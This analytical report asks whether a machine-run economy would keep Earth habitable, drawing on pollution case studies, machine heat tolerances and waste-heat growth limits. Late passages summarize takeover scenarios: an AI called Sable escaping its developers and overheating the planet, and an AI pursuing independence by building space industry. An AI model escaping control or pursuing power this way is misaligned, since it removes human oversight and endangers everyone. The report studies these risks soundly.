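Europe allows a rough comparison of the two forms. Emmerling and colleagues estimate that warming since 2010 had made European output about 1% lower by 2023, which would have cut emissions by about 1%. The European Union's emissions fell by more than a fifth over the same period. Cheaper solar panels and the switch from coal to gas explain part of that fall, but if laws and carbon prices caused even a twentieth of it, they cut emissions about as much as the lost output did.

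Deliberate restraint therefore very likely slows emissions more than the automatic slowdown does at the warming expected this century. Even if the highest damage estimates were correct, losing 45% of output would prevent only about half a degree of warming.

It is much less certain that people restrain pollution because they themselves need a livable planet. The voting studies show that being harmed changes some people's votes, but the effects are local, depend on politics and income, and may not last. People also support climate laws out of concern for others or because they want jobs in clean industries. An economy run by machines could lose these laws but keep most of the automatic slowdown, or it could keep the laws if people could still pass them.

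## What happens when polluters share the harm and when they do not

If people limit pollution because they have to live with it, they should limit it most where they live. The United States is a good place to test this because its factories must report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The reports show that chief executives keep some places cleaner than others. But they most clearly favor the places where they were born, and many of them no longer live there.

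### Plants near the boss's hometown

Plants near a chief executive's hometown release about 30% less toxic pollution than the same company's other plants, according to *CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies*, published in *Management Science*. An earlier draft, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies*, put the difference at 20%. The draft covers 6,120 plants owned by 485 companies between 1992 and 2019. It defines hometown plants as those in the state where the chief executive was born or, under a second definition, those within 100 miles of the home county. It compares plants within the same company and year, and adjusts for differences in size, industry and state.

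To test whether companies were just hiring chief executives from states that were already pressing them to clean up, the researchers looked at 155 companies that had changed chief executives. Pollution fell sharply at plants in the new chief executive's home state and rose by about half at plants in the departing one's. A company that wanted to look green in a state might hire a chief executive from there, which could explain the fall, but it is unlikely to have replaced its chief executive in order to pollute more in the state where the old one grew up.

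The hometown plants polluted less because they changed their materials and processes, not because they produced less. They were about 10% larger than other plants but generated about 14% less toxic waste for their output. They also recycled, or burned for energy, a slightly larger share of the remaining waste. *Not in my backyard* (Andrikogiannopoulou, Ventouri and Yonker, 2025) likewise finds that companies cut waste at its source near the boss's birthplace and did not shift it to other places. However, the draft finds more favoritism in companies that are short of cash, whereas *Not in my backyard* finds more in companies with plenty of it.

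The draft attributes the hometown effect to attachment. People want the place they come from to do well, and they care about their reputation among people who knew them when they were young. Self-protection probably isn't the reason, though the effect looks like the human brake at work. A chief executive born in Ohio may have lived in Connecticut for thirty years, and the effect remains after accounting for whether a plant is in the headquarters state. A distance of 100 miles is also too far to smell anything. In Levine, Lin and Wang's *Pollution and Human Capital Migration* (2018), executives reacted to new toxic plants within two miles of their offices, but not to plants two to five miles away. The main beneficiaries are the residents, whose health was better in areas with more hometown plants.

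Making an AI manager loyal to shareholders would not reproduce this effect. In the draft, favoritism is strongest where shareholders have the least control over managers. It also weakened after a 2003 tax cut on dividends, which gave chief executives who owned a lot of their company's stock more reason to care about profit. Residents benefited because managers spent shareholders' money in ways shareholders might not have chosen, and a perfectly obedient AI manager would not do that.

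The effect on a company's total pollution is small. Only 8.7% of the plants in the draft were in the boss's home state. If those plants are 30% cleaner and otherwise average, the company's total falls by less than 3%.

### Cleaning up or moving away

Plants near headquarters are a better test of self-protection, because senior managers work at headquarters and usually live nearby. In 1995 the US government added 243 chemicals to the list that factories must report. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) followed 38,086 facilities over the next six years. Releases of the added chemicals rose on average, but more slowly at plants in the same city as their headquarters. The difference was 0.044 a year on a logarithmic scale, which adds up to roughly 23% less pollution after six years.

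That fits the idea that managers protect the air they breathe, as does the finding that nearby plants did especially well on the air pollutants most dangerous to inhale. But Doshi and colleagues give two other explanations and can't tell which is right. Managers may be embarrassed when their neighbors read about the pollution, or it may be easier for headquarters to send engineers across town than across the country. An earlier study by sociologists found no difference in pollution between plants in the headquarters state and plants elsewhere, although a state is much bigger than a city.

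Executives can also protect themselves by leaving. *Toxic Emissions and Executive Departures* (Levine, Lin and Wang, 2023) tracked executives at 1,500 listed American companies from 2000 to 2014. In an average year, 12.7% of a company's executives left. If a plant that released toxic chemicals opened within a mile of headquarters, that share rose by 4.8 percentage points the following year. Those who left tended to move to cleaner areas and accept lower pay. The bad air does seem to have been the reason, because new plants that released no toxic chemicals had no such effect, and in the 2018 version of the study, toxic plants had no such effect on outside directors, who are rarely in the building.

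These executives worked for companies near the polluter, so they couldn't order it to install a filter. But they were the kind of residents a mayor listens to, and some of them moved away instead of fighting the plant. Those with the most transferable skills were the most likely to leave. Most people stayed, at least for the first year. The companies that lost executives also lost stock market value, and Levine and colleagues suggest that such losses could lead companies to lobby for stricter pollution laws.

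### London's coal smoke

Londoners spent generations breathing smoke from their own fireplaces. By 1900, bronchitis was the most common cause of death in England, killing 50,000 to 70,000 people a year, according to Mosley's *Clearing the air*. Homes produced more than half of the smoke in British cities, so the polluters and the victims were largely the same people. They kept burning coal anyway, because one family's fire made no noticeable difference to the city's air, and heating a room continuously with gas or electricity cost about twice as much as with coal. Smoke laws dating back to the 1840s did not cover household fires.

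For five days from 5 December 1952, cold, still air trapped smoke over London. Weekly deaths in the city rose from about 945 to 2,484 and were still 1,523 a week later, according to figures Farran quotes in *The Great London Smog of 1952*. The official estimate was around 4,000 deaths, but later research suggests about 12,000. People with weak lungs were in the most danger, but everyone in the city, including the prime minister, Winston Churchill, breathed the same air.

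Ministers were nevertheless slow to act. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, wrote in a memo almost a year later, "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy." Newspapers, doctors and members of Parliament kept pressing for action, and in July 1953 the government appointed a committee of inquiry. The City of London, the financial district, banned smoke in 1954, according to the London Museum's *The Great Smog of 1952*. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in July 1956, after a backbench member forced the government to act by introducing his own bill.

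Parliament took three and a half years to respond to the 1952 smog, after more than a century of campaigns against ordinary smoke. Dialogue Earth points out that everyday pollution killed thousands more people each year than the smog did, but people at the time largely overlooked it.

The Act let local councils ban smoke in designated areas, with grants to cover most of the cost of converting a fireplace. Factories got up to seven years to comply. The Act did not cover sulfur dioxide, because officials believed that industry had no way to remove it. Even with these concessions, progress was slow. Another London smog killed about 700 people in 1962. London did not finish its smoke control program until 1980, and Greater Manchester took until 1990. Mining towns resisted longest, because miners received coal as part of their pay.

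*The UK Clean Air Act, Black Smoke, and Infant Mortality* (Fukushima, 2021) reports that London's smoke fell between 1956 and 1990 from thirty times the level that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers safe to just above it. The Clean Air Act's share of this fall is uncertain. Fukushima studied 58 other English towns and cities and found that smoke control areas explained 18% of the fall in smoke there between 1957 and 1973. The Act as a whole probably did more, because this figure leaves out both its separate ban on dark smoke from chimneys and the households that switched fuel before their local ban began. But natural gas from the North Sea arrived in 1967, and many families would have given up coal anyway once they could easily heat the whole house with gas.

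The Mayor of London's *Seventy years on from the Great Smog* (2022) has the same problem when it estimates that 1,633 more Londoners would die each year if Parliament had never passed the Clean Air Acts. City officials got that number by imagining present-day London burning the fuels of 1952. Without the Acts, London would have been smokier for longer, but it would very probably have stopped using coal for heating by now.

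### Beijing's smog

In January 2013, smog covered Beijing and much of northern China for weeks. The US embassy's monitor recorded almost 900 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air, while the WHO advised a daily average of no more than 25. China's leaders live and work in central Beijing, so they were exposed too. But they had been breathing bad air for years, and they could partly escape it. In 2011 a Chinese manufacturer had boasted of supplying air purifiers for their compound.

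By 2013, ordinary residents could also see how bad the air was. The embassy had been publishing hourly readings since 2008, and people compared them with the milder official reports. The government eventually began to publish its own figures for fine particles, and in September 2013, eight months after the worst of the smog, it issued a national plan with targets for each region. Beijing's annual average for fine particles fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic meter in 2013 to 58 in 2017 and about 30 in 2024, which is still six times the WHO's current guideline of 5.

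The government closed old steel mills, tightened emission limits for power stations and factories, and replaced coal boilers. The atmospheric scientist Qiang Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that these measures explained most of the national improvement up to 2017, and that changes in the weather explained little. The clean-up also left villagers in the province around Beijing cold in the winter of 2017, because officials had removed their coal stoves before there was enough gas for heating.

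Part of Beijing's improvement came from moving the pollution elsewhere. Before the 2008 Olympics, the city had already begun moving its largest steelworks to the coast, about 200 kilometers away. The campaign also did much less to limit China's carbon dioxide emissions, which rose from about 10 billion tonnes in 2013 to about 12 billion in 2024. China's leaders needed a stable climate as much as anyone, but they acted much faster on the air pollution in their own capital.

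China also shows that people can get pollution reduced even when they cannot vote out the government. Its leaders worried about public anger, and they still needed the people who were angry. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that dependence.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was already thinning badly each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

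The people most at risk had a lot of political power. Ultraviolet light causes skin cancer mainly in people with pale skin, many of whom lived in the rich countries that made most of the CFCs. President Ronald Reagan, whose government backed the treaty, had skin cancers removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987. People could protect themselves from some of the harm. Newspapers reported in 1987 that Reagan's interior secretary preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, and environmentalists pointed out that these wouldn't protect fish and crops.

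The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $1,363 billion in benefits, mostly from preventing cancer deaths over many decades, even if no other country took part. With a return of about $65 for every dollar spent, the United States had little reason to free ride. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared these figures with an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Newer estimates of climate damage would make Kyoto look much better, but American politicians did not have them when they rejected it.

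Substitutes kept the cost down. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought limits for years but supported an international agreement in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the gases the treaty controls. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments didn't agree to limit those until 2016.

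### Moving pollution onto other people

A polluter under pressure can clean up or move somewhere with less pressure. The American reporting rules that slowed pollution near company headquarters also led some plants to move. *How toxic facility relocation depends on community pressure* (Mosiman, 2021) describes University of Illinois research showing that plants that release toxic chemicals tend to leave richer, better-educated areas for poorer, less-educated ones. Many of the plants grew when they moved and released more than before. Some companies planned the move before their pollution figures came out because they expected an outcry.

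If a rule covers only some of a company's plants, the company can shift production to the others without moving any buildings. Those other plants may be in rural areas with fewer doctors. According to Missouri University of Science and Technology, the highest toxic releases in the United States often come from plants in poor, rural or minority communities. The university adds that some plants pollute far less than others in the same area, so location doesn't fully determine how much a plant pollutes.

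Trade does the same thing between countries. Another team led by Qiang Zhang estimated in 2017 that fine particles caused 3.45 million early deaths worldwide in 2007, and that 22% of them came from making goods for people in other parts of the world. Shoppers in the United States and western Europe accounted for more than 108,000 deaths in China, which they hadn't chosen to cause and most didn't know about.

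Car batteries are a clearer case, because the pollution moved after a particular law changed. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air. This gave American voters the cleaner air they had wanted, but it also made recycling old batteries there more expensive. The economists Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose, and that more babies near Mexican recycling plants were born underweight.

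Most polluters don't move, however. Air pollution from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) traced nearly all of this drop to cleaner ways of making the same products, which they attributed mainly to stricter regulation. Very little came from giving up dirty industries and importing the goods instead. Moving a factory is expensive, so a strict local law often leads polluters to clean up.

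### Wild animals

In all of these cases the polluters and their victims were at least the same species. Wild animals are the closest existing parallel to people in a machine economy. They need particular places to live and feed, they own nothing, and they have no say in what people build. People usually wipe them out as a side effect of pursuing other goals, as when someone drains a marsh to make a field and the frogs die.

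The results have been bad for wild animals, while the animals people raise for food have grown in number. Wild mammals now make up about 4% of the total weight of all mammals, and the rest is people and livestock. WWF's 2024 *Living Planet Report* found that the wildlife populations it tracks had shrunk by an average of 73% since 1970. This doesn't mean that 73% of animals have gone, since a few collapsing populations can pull the average down sharply. The main cause on land is clearly that people took the habitat, mostly for farming, much as machine companies take the farmland in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

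People also protect animals they have no use for, such as bald eagles, which weakens the parallel. In 1963 there were 417 known nesting pairs of bald eagles in the United States outside Alaska. The government banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972, and by 2019 there were over 71,000 pairs. Farmers could buy other insecticides, though, so the ban was fairly cheap, and some people wanted it for the sake of their own health.

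People protect other species less reliably when protection costs more. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act the following year, and the valley is now under a reservoir. The fish survived because biologists had moved some of them to other rivers.

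Governments, charities and companies spend very roughly $130 billion a year on protecting nature, or about 0.15% of world output. If a machine economy of today's size spent the same share on people, each person would get about $20 a year, which is too little to survive on. In an economy a thousand times larger, each would get about $20,000. So even a weak concern for people could keep them alive in a very rich machine economy, which is close to Christiano's point about the falling cost of feeding them. But the money would have to come before the farmland was gone, and people have mostly started paying for conservation after the animals became rare.

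People have also destroyed animals that they did need. In the 1990s, farmers in India began giving cattle a cheap painkiller that poisons vultures, and nearly all the vultures died. Carcasses rotted in the fields and near water, and stray dogs multiplied. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated in 2024 that this led to about 500,000 extra human deaths in five years. India banned the veterinary use of the drug in 2006. Needing something doesn't protect it if nobody notices the need in time, so a machine economy could still harm people if it overlooked some way in which it depended on them.

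The comparison with frogs whose marsh people drained is too gloomy in one respect, because people are designing the machines and still own them. People can try to design them to give human life more weight than people give the lives of frogs, and can write laws while they still have the power to enforce them.

### Why some harm leads to action

The cases differ in how quickly the harm arrived, how easy it was to see, how much power the victims had, how much the remedy cost and whether the people in charge could escape the harm.

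| Case | Speed | Visibility | Power of the victims | Cost of the remedy | Escape for those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smog | Days | Obvious | Voters in the capital | Moderate, then low once gas arrived | Hard |
| Beijing smog | Weeks at its worst | Obvious, with hourly readings | No vote, but able to cause unrest | High but affordable | Partial, with purifiers |
| Ozone loss | Decades ahead | Invisible, but measured | Voters in rich countries | Low | Partial, with hats |
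| Relocated pollution | Years | Mostly local | Low | Often higher than the cost of moving | Easy |
| Loss of wildlife | Decades | Scattered | None | High where land is valuable | Unnecessary |

How quickly pollution causes harm matters less than it seems to. The smog led Parliament to act within a few years, but governments acted on the ozone layer before most of the harm had occurred. To do that, they needed a measurement that people trusted.

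The victims' power and the cost of the remedy fit these cases best. Governments acted when the victims had influence and the remedy was affordable. Protection for victims without influence depended on whether it was cheap and whether somebody happened to care. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, which are famous partly because they ended well. Climate change falls between the two groups, because its victims include both voters in rich countries and islanders with no influence over those countries, and because clean energy has only recently become cheap.

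Sharing the harm did less on its own to limit pollution than the argument about human dependence requires. Macmillan breathed London's air and still thought it would be enough to look busy. He and his colleagues changed course because newspapers, doctors and members of Parliament kept pressing them. If that is typical, whether the managers of an AI-run economy need clean air matters less than whether the people who need it can still put pressure on them.

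## The environmental limits of machine industry

Machines break down in bad conditions too. Servers overheat, rivers get too warm to cool power stations, and a speck of dust can ruin a computer chip. If such failures began at low enough levels of warming and pollution, a machine economy would have to keep the planet fairly cool and clean to keep running, and people would benefit even if nobody was trying to protect them. Most hazards, though, either harm people before they harm machines or can be kept away from machines by housing them indoors.

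### Heat

The main standard for servers comes from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers. It recommends air of 18–27 °C at the server's intake and allows up to 45 °C for the toughest air-cooled models. Above their temperature limits, chips slow themselves down and fail more often (Chamayou, 2026). If the cooling stops altogether, operators have to shut everything down quickly to prevent permanent damage. In Chamayou's example, an air-conditioning failure near Chicago halted trading in crude oil, gold and US government bonds. It happened in November 2025, so hot weather was not to blame.

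In July 2022, when London reached 40 °C for the first time, the heat caused cooling failures at data centers run by Google and Oracle, and at two that belonged to a large London hospital group, whose doctors had to go back to paper records. CASTAC's *Can a Data Center Sweat?* (2026) gives 40 °C as the point at which even the most advanced cooling systems begin to struggle. About 2,800 more older people than usual died during England's heatwaves that summer.

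These data centers failed at that temperature largely because engineers had designed them for British weather. Others in the Persian Gulf keep running through summers above 45 °C because their owners bought bigger chillers. The chips can run at 80 °C, so fairly hot water can cool them, and some of the newest AI servers accept water at 45 °C. A cooling tower cools water by evaporation, as sweat cools skin, and can bring it to within about 5 °C of the wet-bulb temperature. It could keep those servers running at a wet-bulb temperature of 40 °C, whereas healthy young adults begin to overheat at about 31 °C.

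Solar panels are tougher still. To pass the standard certification test, a panel has to survive 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity. Heat does reduce its output, by 0.3–0.4% per degree. Gas turbines lose roughly 0.5–0.9% per degree because hot air is thinner. American Scientist's *Engineering for Heat Waves* (2023) adds that many machines, including cars and airplanes, wear out faster in extreme heat.

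Some of the limits on power stations are rules that people have set. The French utility EDF cuts the output of its nuclear reactors in hot summers because the law restricts how much it may warm the rivers, mainly to protect fish. A machine economy could drop that law and keep the reactors running. Regulators can also change safety limits. In August 2012 a reactor at Millstone in Connecticut shut down for nearly two weeks because its cooling seawater had passed 24 °C, and the regulator later raised the limit to about 27 °C.

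### Water, dust and gases

Chip factories need cleaner surroundings than people do. They filter nearly all the dust out of the air, keep the temperature in some rooms steady to within a fraction of a degree, and can each use tens of millions of liters of purified water a day. So one reply to the argument about machine industry is that such an industry would protect clean air and water because it needs them.

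During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government cut off irrigation to more than 70,000 hectares of farmland to save water for homes and industry. Chip factories had to use somewhat less water and brought in more by tanker truck, but they kept running. The government compensated the farmers, which a government that no longer needed them might not do.

Factories can also pay for water that farmers can't afford. Desalinated seawater costs about $0.50 or more per cubic meter, and growing a tonne of wheat takes over 1,000 cubic meters of water, most of which normally falls as rain. Supplying all of it by desalination would cost at least $500, roughly twice what the wheat sells for. Water at that price is a minor expense for a factory that makes billions of dollars' worth of chips a year.

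Some gases harm machines at lower concentrations than they harm people. Hydrogen sulfide begins to corrode electronics at a few parts per billion, while safety limits for workers are around 1–20 parts per million. Around 2010, corrosion became a common cause of server failures in polluted Asian cities, partly because manufacturers had switched to lead-free circuit boards. ASHRAE advised operators to filter the air coming into their buildings, which protected the servers but did not reduce pollution for people living nearby.

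| Hazard | People and crops | Machines | Who reaches the limit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humid heat | People overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C | Water-cooled servers can run at about 40 °C | People |
| Dry heat | Maize yields drop above about 30 °C | Many servers need chillers above 35 °C | Crops |
| Lack of fresh water | Most crops need cheap water | Factories can afford to purify seawater | Crops |
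| Dust and smoke | Harm begins at very low levels | Chip factories need cleaner air still, but filter it | Machines, if unfiltered |
| Hydrogen sulfide | Limits for workers of 1–20 parts per million | Corrosion begins at a few parts per billion | Machines, if unfiltered |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.1% of the air can kill within hours | No damage | People |

Solar panels are the strongest reason for industry to keep outdoor air clean, because they have to be outdoors. Michael Bergin and colleagues estimated in 2017 that dust and smog cut solar output by 17–25% in the dustiest and most polluted parts of India, China and the Arabian Peninsula. A machine company would gain something from cleaner air there, but it could also make up for a 20% loss by installing 25% more panels. The smog in those places was already killing people.

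People can also shelter from bad air and heat, but they can't enclose the farmland that feeds them. A chip factory needs a roof over only a few city blocks, while the world's cropland covers 15 million square kilometers. Industrial demand for clean air and water therefore protects people only where cleaning up the outdoors is cheaper than filtering the air and water that factories take in.

### Hotter air and dearer cooling

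A second reply is that a hotter planet would slow machines down by making them more expensive to cool. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives a formula for the most computing that a data center can get out of its electricity. Leaving out losses in the wiring, it is:

share of power left for computing = COP / (1 + COP)

The coefficient of performance (COP) is the number of units of heat that a cooling system removes for each unit of electricity it uses. If a data center's chiller removes five units, 5/6 of the data center's electricity, or 83%, goes to computing. If the weather gets 10 °C hotter and the chiller removes only four, that share falls to 80%, so the data center does 4% less computing with the same electricity.

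That is a loss of about 0.4% per degree. Woodard and colleagues' central estimate is that emissions from today's economy fall by 3.1% per degree, nearly eight times as much. Solar panels and gas turbines also lose less than 1% per degree. Floods and storms would add to the damage, but on these figures heat alone would barely slow a machine economy.

An owner who wanted the same amount of computing as before would also have to use 4% more electricity, which would release more heat. More expensive cooling would therefore increase the warming slightly.

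### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. A server turns its electricity into heat immediately, and a truck warms its brakes, the road and the air. This waste heat escapes to space fairly quickly and doesn't build up for centuries as carbon dioxide does. But a planet that releases more heat has to be warmer to radiate it away. Clean energy doesn't solve this, because a fusion plant would release heat too.

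Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. The Earth's surface covers 510 trillion square meters, so waste heat averages:

20 trillion watts / 510 trillion square meters ≈ 0.039 watts per square meter

The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square meter, roughly 70 times as much as the heat released by human energy use. Even a large data center adds little heat to the land around it. A 100-megawatt data center that spread its heat evenly over everything within 10 kilometers would add 0.3 watts per square meter, compared with about 200 from the sun. A widely reported paper found warming up to 10 kilometers from data centers, but the blogger Andy Masley thinks it mostly measured roofs that were hotter than the grass they had replaced.

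Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square meter and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. For waste heat to match that, energy use would have to grow about 95-fold:

years needed = ln(95) / ln(1 + annual growth rate)

At 2% a year, close to the average since 1800, this takes about 230 years. At 10% it takes 48 years, and at 30% it takes 17.

Some researchers expect automated industry to grow faster than any of these rates. Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* (2025) that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with a physicist, gives a similar figure and adds that competition would make it hard for anyone to limit growth. If machine industry started with 1% of today's energy use and doubled every year, it would produce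 this much heat in about 13 years.

Such an economy would face other limits, too. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* points out that a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than its panels can generate the energy used to make them. Good panels today do that in about a year, so this limit still allows fast growth.

The next table shows how long growth would take to reach more dangerous levels. Its figures for a runaway greenhouse use the climate models cited by Abbot and Malani (2025) in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*. In those models, a runaway begins when the planet receives the equivalent of 10–21% more sunlight.

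| Waste heat equivalent to | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C of warming | 95 | 230 | 48 | 17 |
| 6 °C of warming | 190 | 265 | 55 | 20 |
| Start of a runaway greenhouse | 620–1,300 | 325–360 | 67–75 | 25–27 |

Waste heat limits machine industry because enough of it would cause a runaway greenhouse, which would eventually destroy nearly any industry on the surface. But to reach that limit, energy use would have to grow three- to sevenfold from the level that causes 6 °C of warming, when many people would already be in serious trouble. At 30% annual growth, that would take only five to seven years. Because the oceans take centuries to warm fully, machine industry growing that fast could commit the planet to lethal heat before anyone had felt much of it.

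### Energy from sunlight

Sunlight changes the calculation. If a solar panel absorbs light that the ground would have absorbed anyway, the electricity it makes adds no heat to the planet as a whole, because the same energy would have warmed the ground. A panel adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the extra heat as:

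extra heat = power × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

Here A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3, and Aₛ is the share that the panels reflect. Even if the panels were perfectly black and turned all the light into useful power, they would add only 30% as much heat as the same amount of energy from fusion.

Real panels do worse, since they turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. Suppose a pale desert reflects 35% of sunlight and the panels on it reflect 10%. The desert then absorbs an extra 25% of the sunlight, while the panels turn 20% into electricity, so each unit of electricity adds 1.25 units of heat. That is still less than half the heat a nuclear plant releases per unit of electricity. Over a dark forest or lake, the panels might add almost none.

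A solar-powered economy would probably run short of land first. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated on his blog, Do the Math, that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, solar panels would cover all the world's land in about 275 years, and asked where people would then grow food. He assumed no gaps between the panels. At the density of real solar farms, all the land would supply 750–1,500 terawatts, or 37–75 times today's energy use. People could therefore avoid the heat but still starve for lack of farmland, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

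### How long growth can last

Balbi and Lingam, both physicists, studied how long any technological civilization could keep expanding on a planet like Earth. In their model, the planet radiates as much heat as it receives from the sun and from industry. They assume that all the energy people use becomes waste heat, that energy use grows at a constant rate from its level around 1800, and that clouds, ice and greenhouse gases stay the same. At about 1% growth a year, the modeled planet becomes uninhabitable in less than about 1,000 years.

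Their lowest danger level is 6 °C of warming, at which most ecosystems could collapse, according to some ecological models. At 12 °C, large regions would be too hot for people and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet would start losing its water to space. By their equation, 1% annual growth in energy use from today's level would cause 6 °C of warming after a little over 600 years and 42 °C after about 850.

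The model probably overestimates how much time people have. It produces only 1.1 °C of warming from the heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, because it leaves out effects such as the extra water vapor in warmer air. On the other hand, nobody knows whether energy use can grow steadily for centuries. Balbi and Lingam note that the damage might cause civilization to collapse without dying out, which would slow the growth. Such a collapse would be an extreme form of the automatic slowdown.

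Efficiency gains don't add much time in a model like this. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay each of these dates by about 230 years at 1% growth, but by only 24 years at 10%.

Nachtrieb and Smith reach a more alarming result by using the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, 15% a year. They calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, points out that people would die long before that. By the same method, waste heat would match the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide after about 30 years.

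The 67-year estimate is too low because it applies AI's growth rate to all the energy the world uses. In 2024 AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity, by the paper's own figures, and less than 0.3% of its total energy. Starting from AI's share of total energy adds about 40 years to the estimate. Smith also works for Blue Origin, a space company that stands to gain if industry has to leave the planet.

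Abbot and Malani are more hopeful, because an economy can grow without using more energy. Between 1965 and 2020, income per person rose by 1.73% a year and population by 1.54%, but energy use rose by only 2.07%, since each unit of energy produced more. If population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would rise by 0.53% a year, and the runaway greenhouse would be 1,500–2,000 years away. But much of that slowdown comes from people having fewer children, whereas an economy whose workers are machines can build as many workers as its materials and energy allow.

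*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century, because the economy is still far from them. That fits these numbers fairly well. An economy could grow 95-fold before its waste heat had the same warming effect as a doubling of carbon dioxide, so heat wouldn't prevent an industrial explosion from starting.

A machine economy could also try to cool the planet by blocking sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. This would work for machines powered by fusion, but crops would get less light.

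### Heat in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, describe waste heat making the Earth unlivable. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers and eventually builds tiny machines and fusion reactors. According to Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, Sable keeps building until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, and the oceans boil off as coolant. The heat is a by-product, not a weapon, and Sable has no reason to stop at the temperature people need, so the story is a version of Critch and Krueger's human fragility argument.

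The story is right that people would reach their environmental limits before well-designed machines would. Its events move quickly because of an imagined technology, fusion generators that, according to The Spectator, copy themselves every hour. At that rate, an industry as large as today's would grow 95-fold in less than seven hours. Boiling away the oceans would take longer, because it would require about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the sun in 1,000 years. Johnson found the scenario close to science fiction and too abstract to be frightening. Without the hourly copying, the same process would take years or decades, giving people time to notice it.

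### Moving off the planet

Fast-growing machine industry might move into space before it overheated the Earth. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, asks why advanced machines would need the Earth in the long run, when there is far more energy and material elsewhere. He argues that an AI that wanted independence might do better to cooperate with people than to fight them while it built up industry in space. Abbot and Malani agree that waste heat would no longer limit industry if it moved there.

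Moving only the power stations into space would help much less. If satellites beamed electricity down to factories on the ground, the factories would still turn it into heat. This would spare the Earth only the power stations' waste heat, which might be two-thirds of the total for a nuclear plant. At 10% annual growth, that would delay the same amount of heating by about 12 years.

Moving the factories into space would take time. Potapov expects early industry there to depend on Earth for precision parts, and thinks independence could take several decades to a century. That would be fast enough at 2% annual growth. At 30%, waste heat would match the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide after 17 years, when most factories would probably still be on Earth.

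Machines in space could harm people too. The book's online supplement, *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, describes an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. The collectors would block sunlight from reaching the Earth unless the AI left a gap, and the infrared radiation they gave off could cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

Leaving the gap would deprive the AI of very little energy, since the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky compares asking the AI for this light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says that Arnault would refuse. But people spend 0.15% of world output on protecting nature, a fraction more than three million times as large as the Earth's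 share of sunlight, so an AI that cared about people even a little would probably leave the gap, though Yudkowsky expects that it wouldn't care at all.

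## Who can slow the AI industry today

The AI industry is the closest existing thing to the machine economy in Critch's stories. Its servers need no food or clean air, it is growing fast, and much of its new electricity comes from burning gas. But people still own it, and those who live near its data centers can still take it to court. In the first half of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed American data centers worth almost $200 billion, yet the industry kept growing about as fast as forecasters had expected.

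### Electricity, carbon and water

The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Electricity use at data centers built for AI rose 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as video and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

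Emissions from data centers are still small. The IEA expects them to double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, equal to 0.6% of what the world emits now. At that rate, data centers would take more than 500 years to warm the planet by 0.1 °C. So the industry is evidence of how people react to machines that pollute a particular place, but not yet of whether people would stop machines from overheating the planet.

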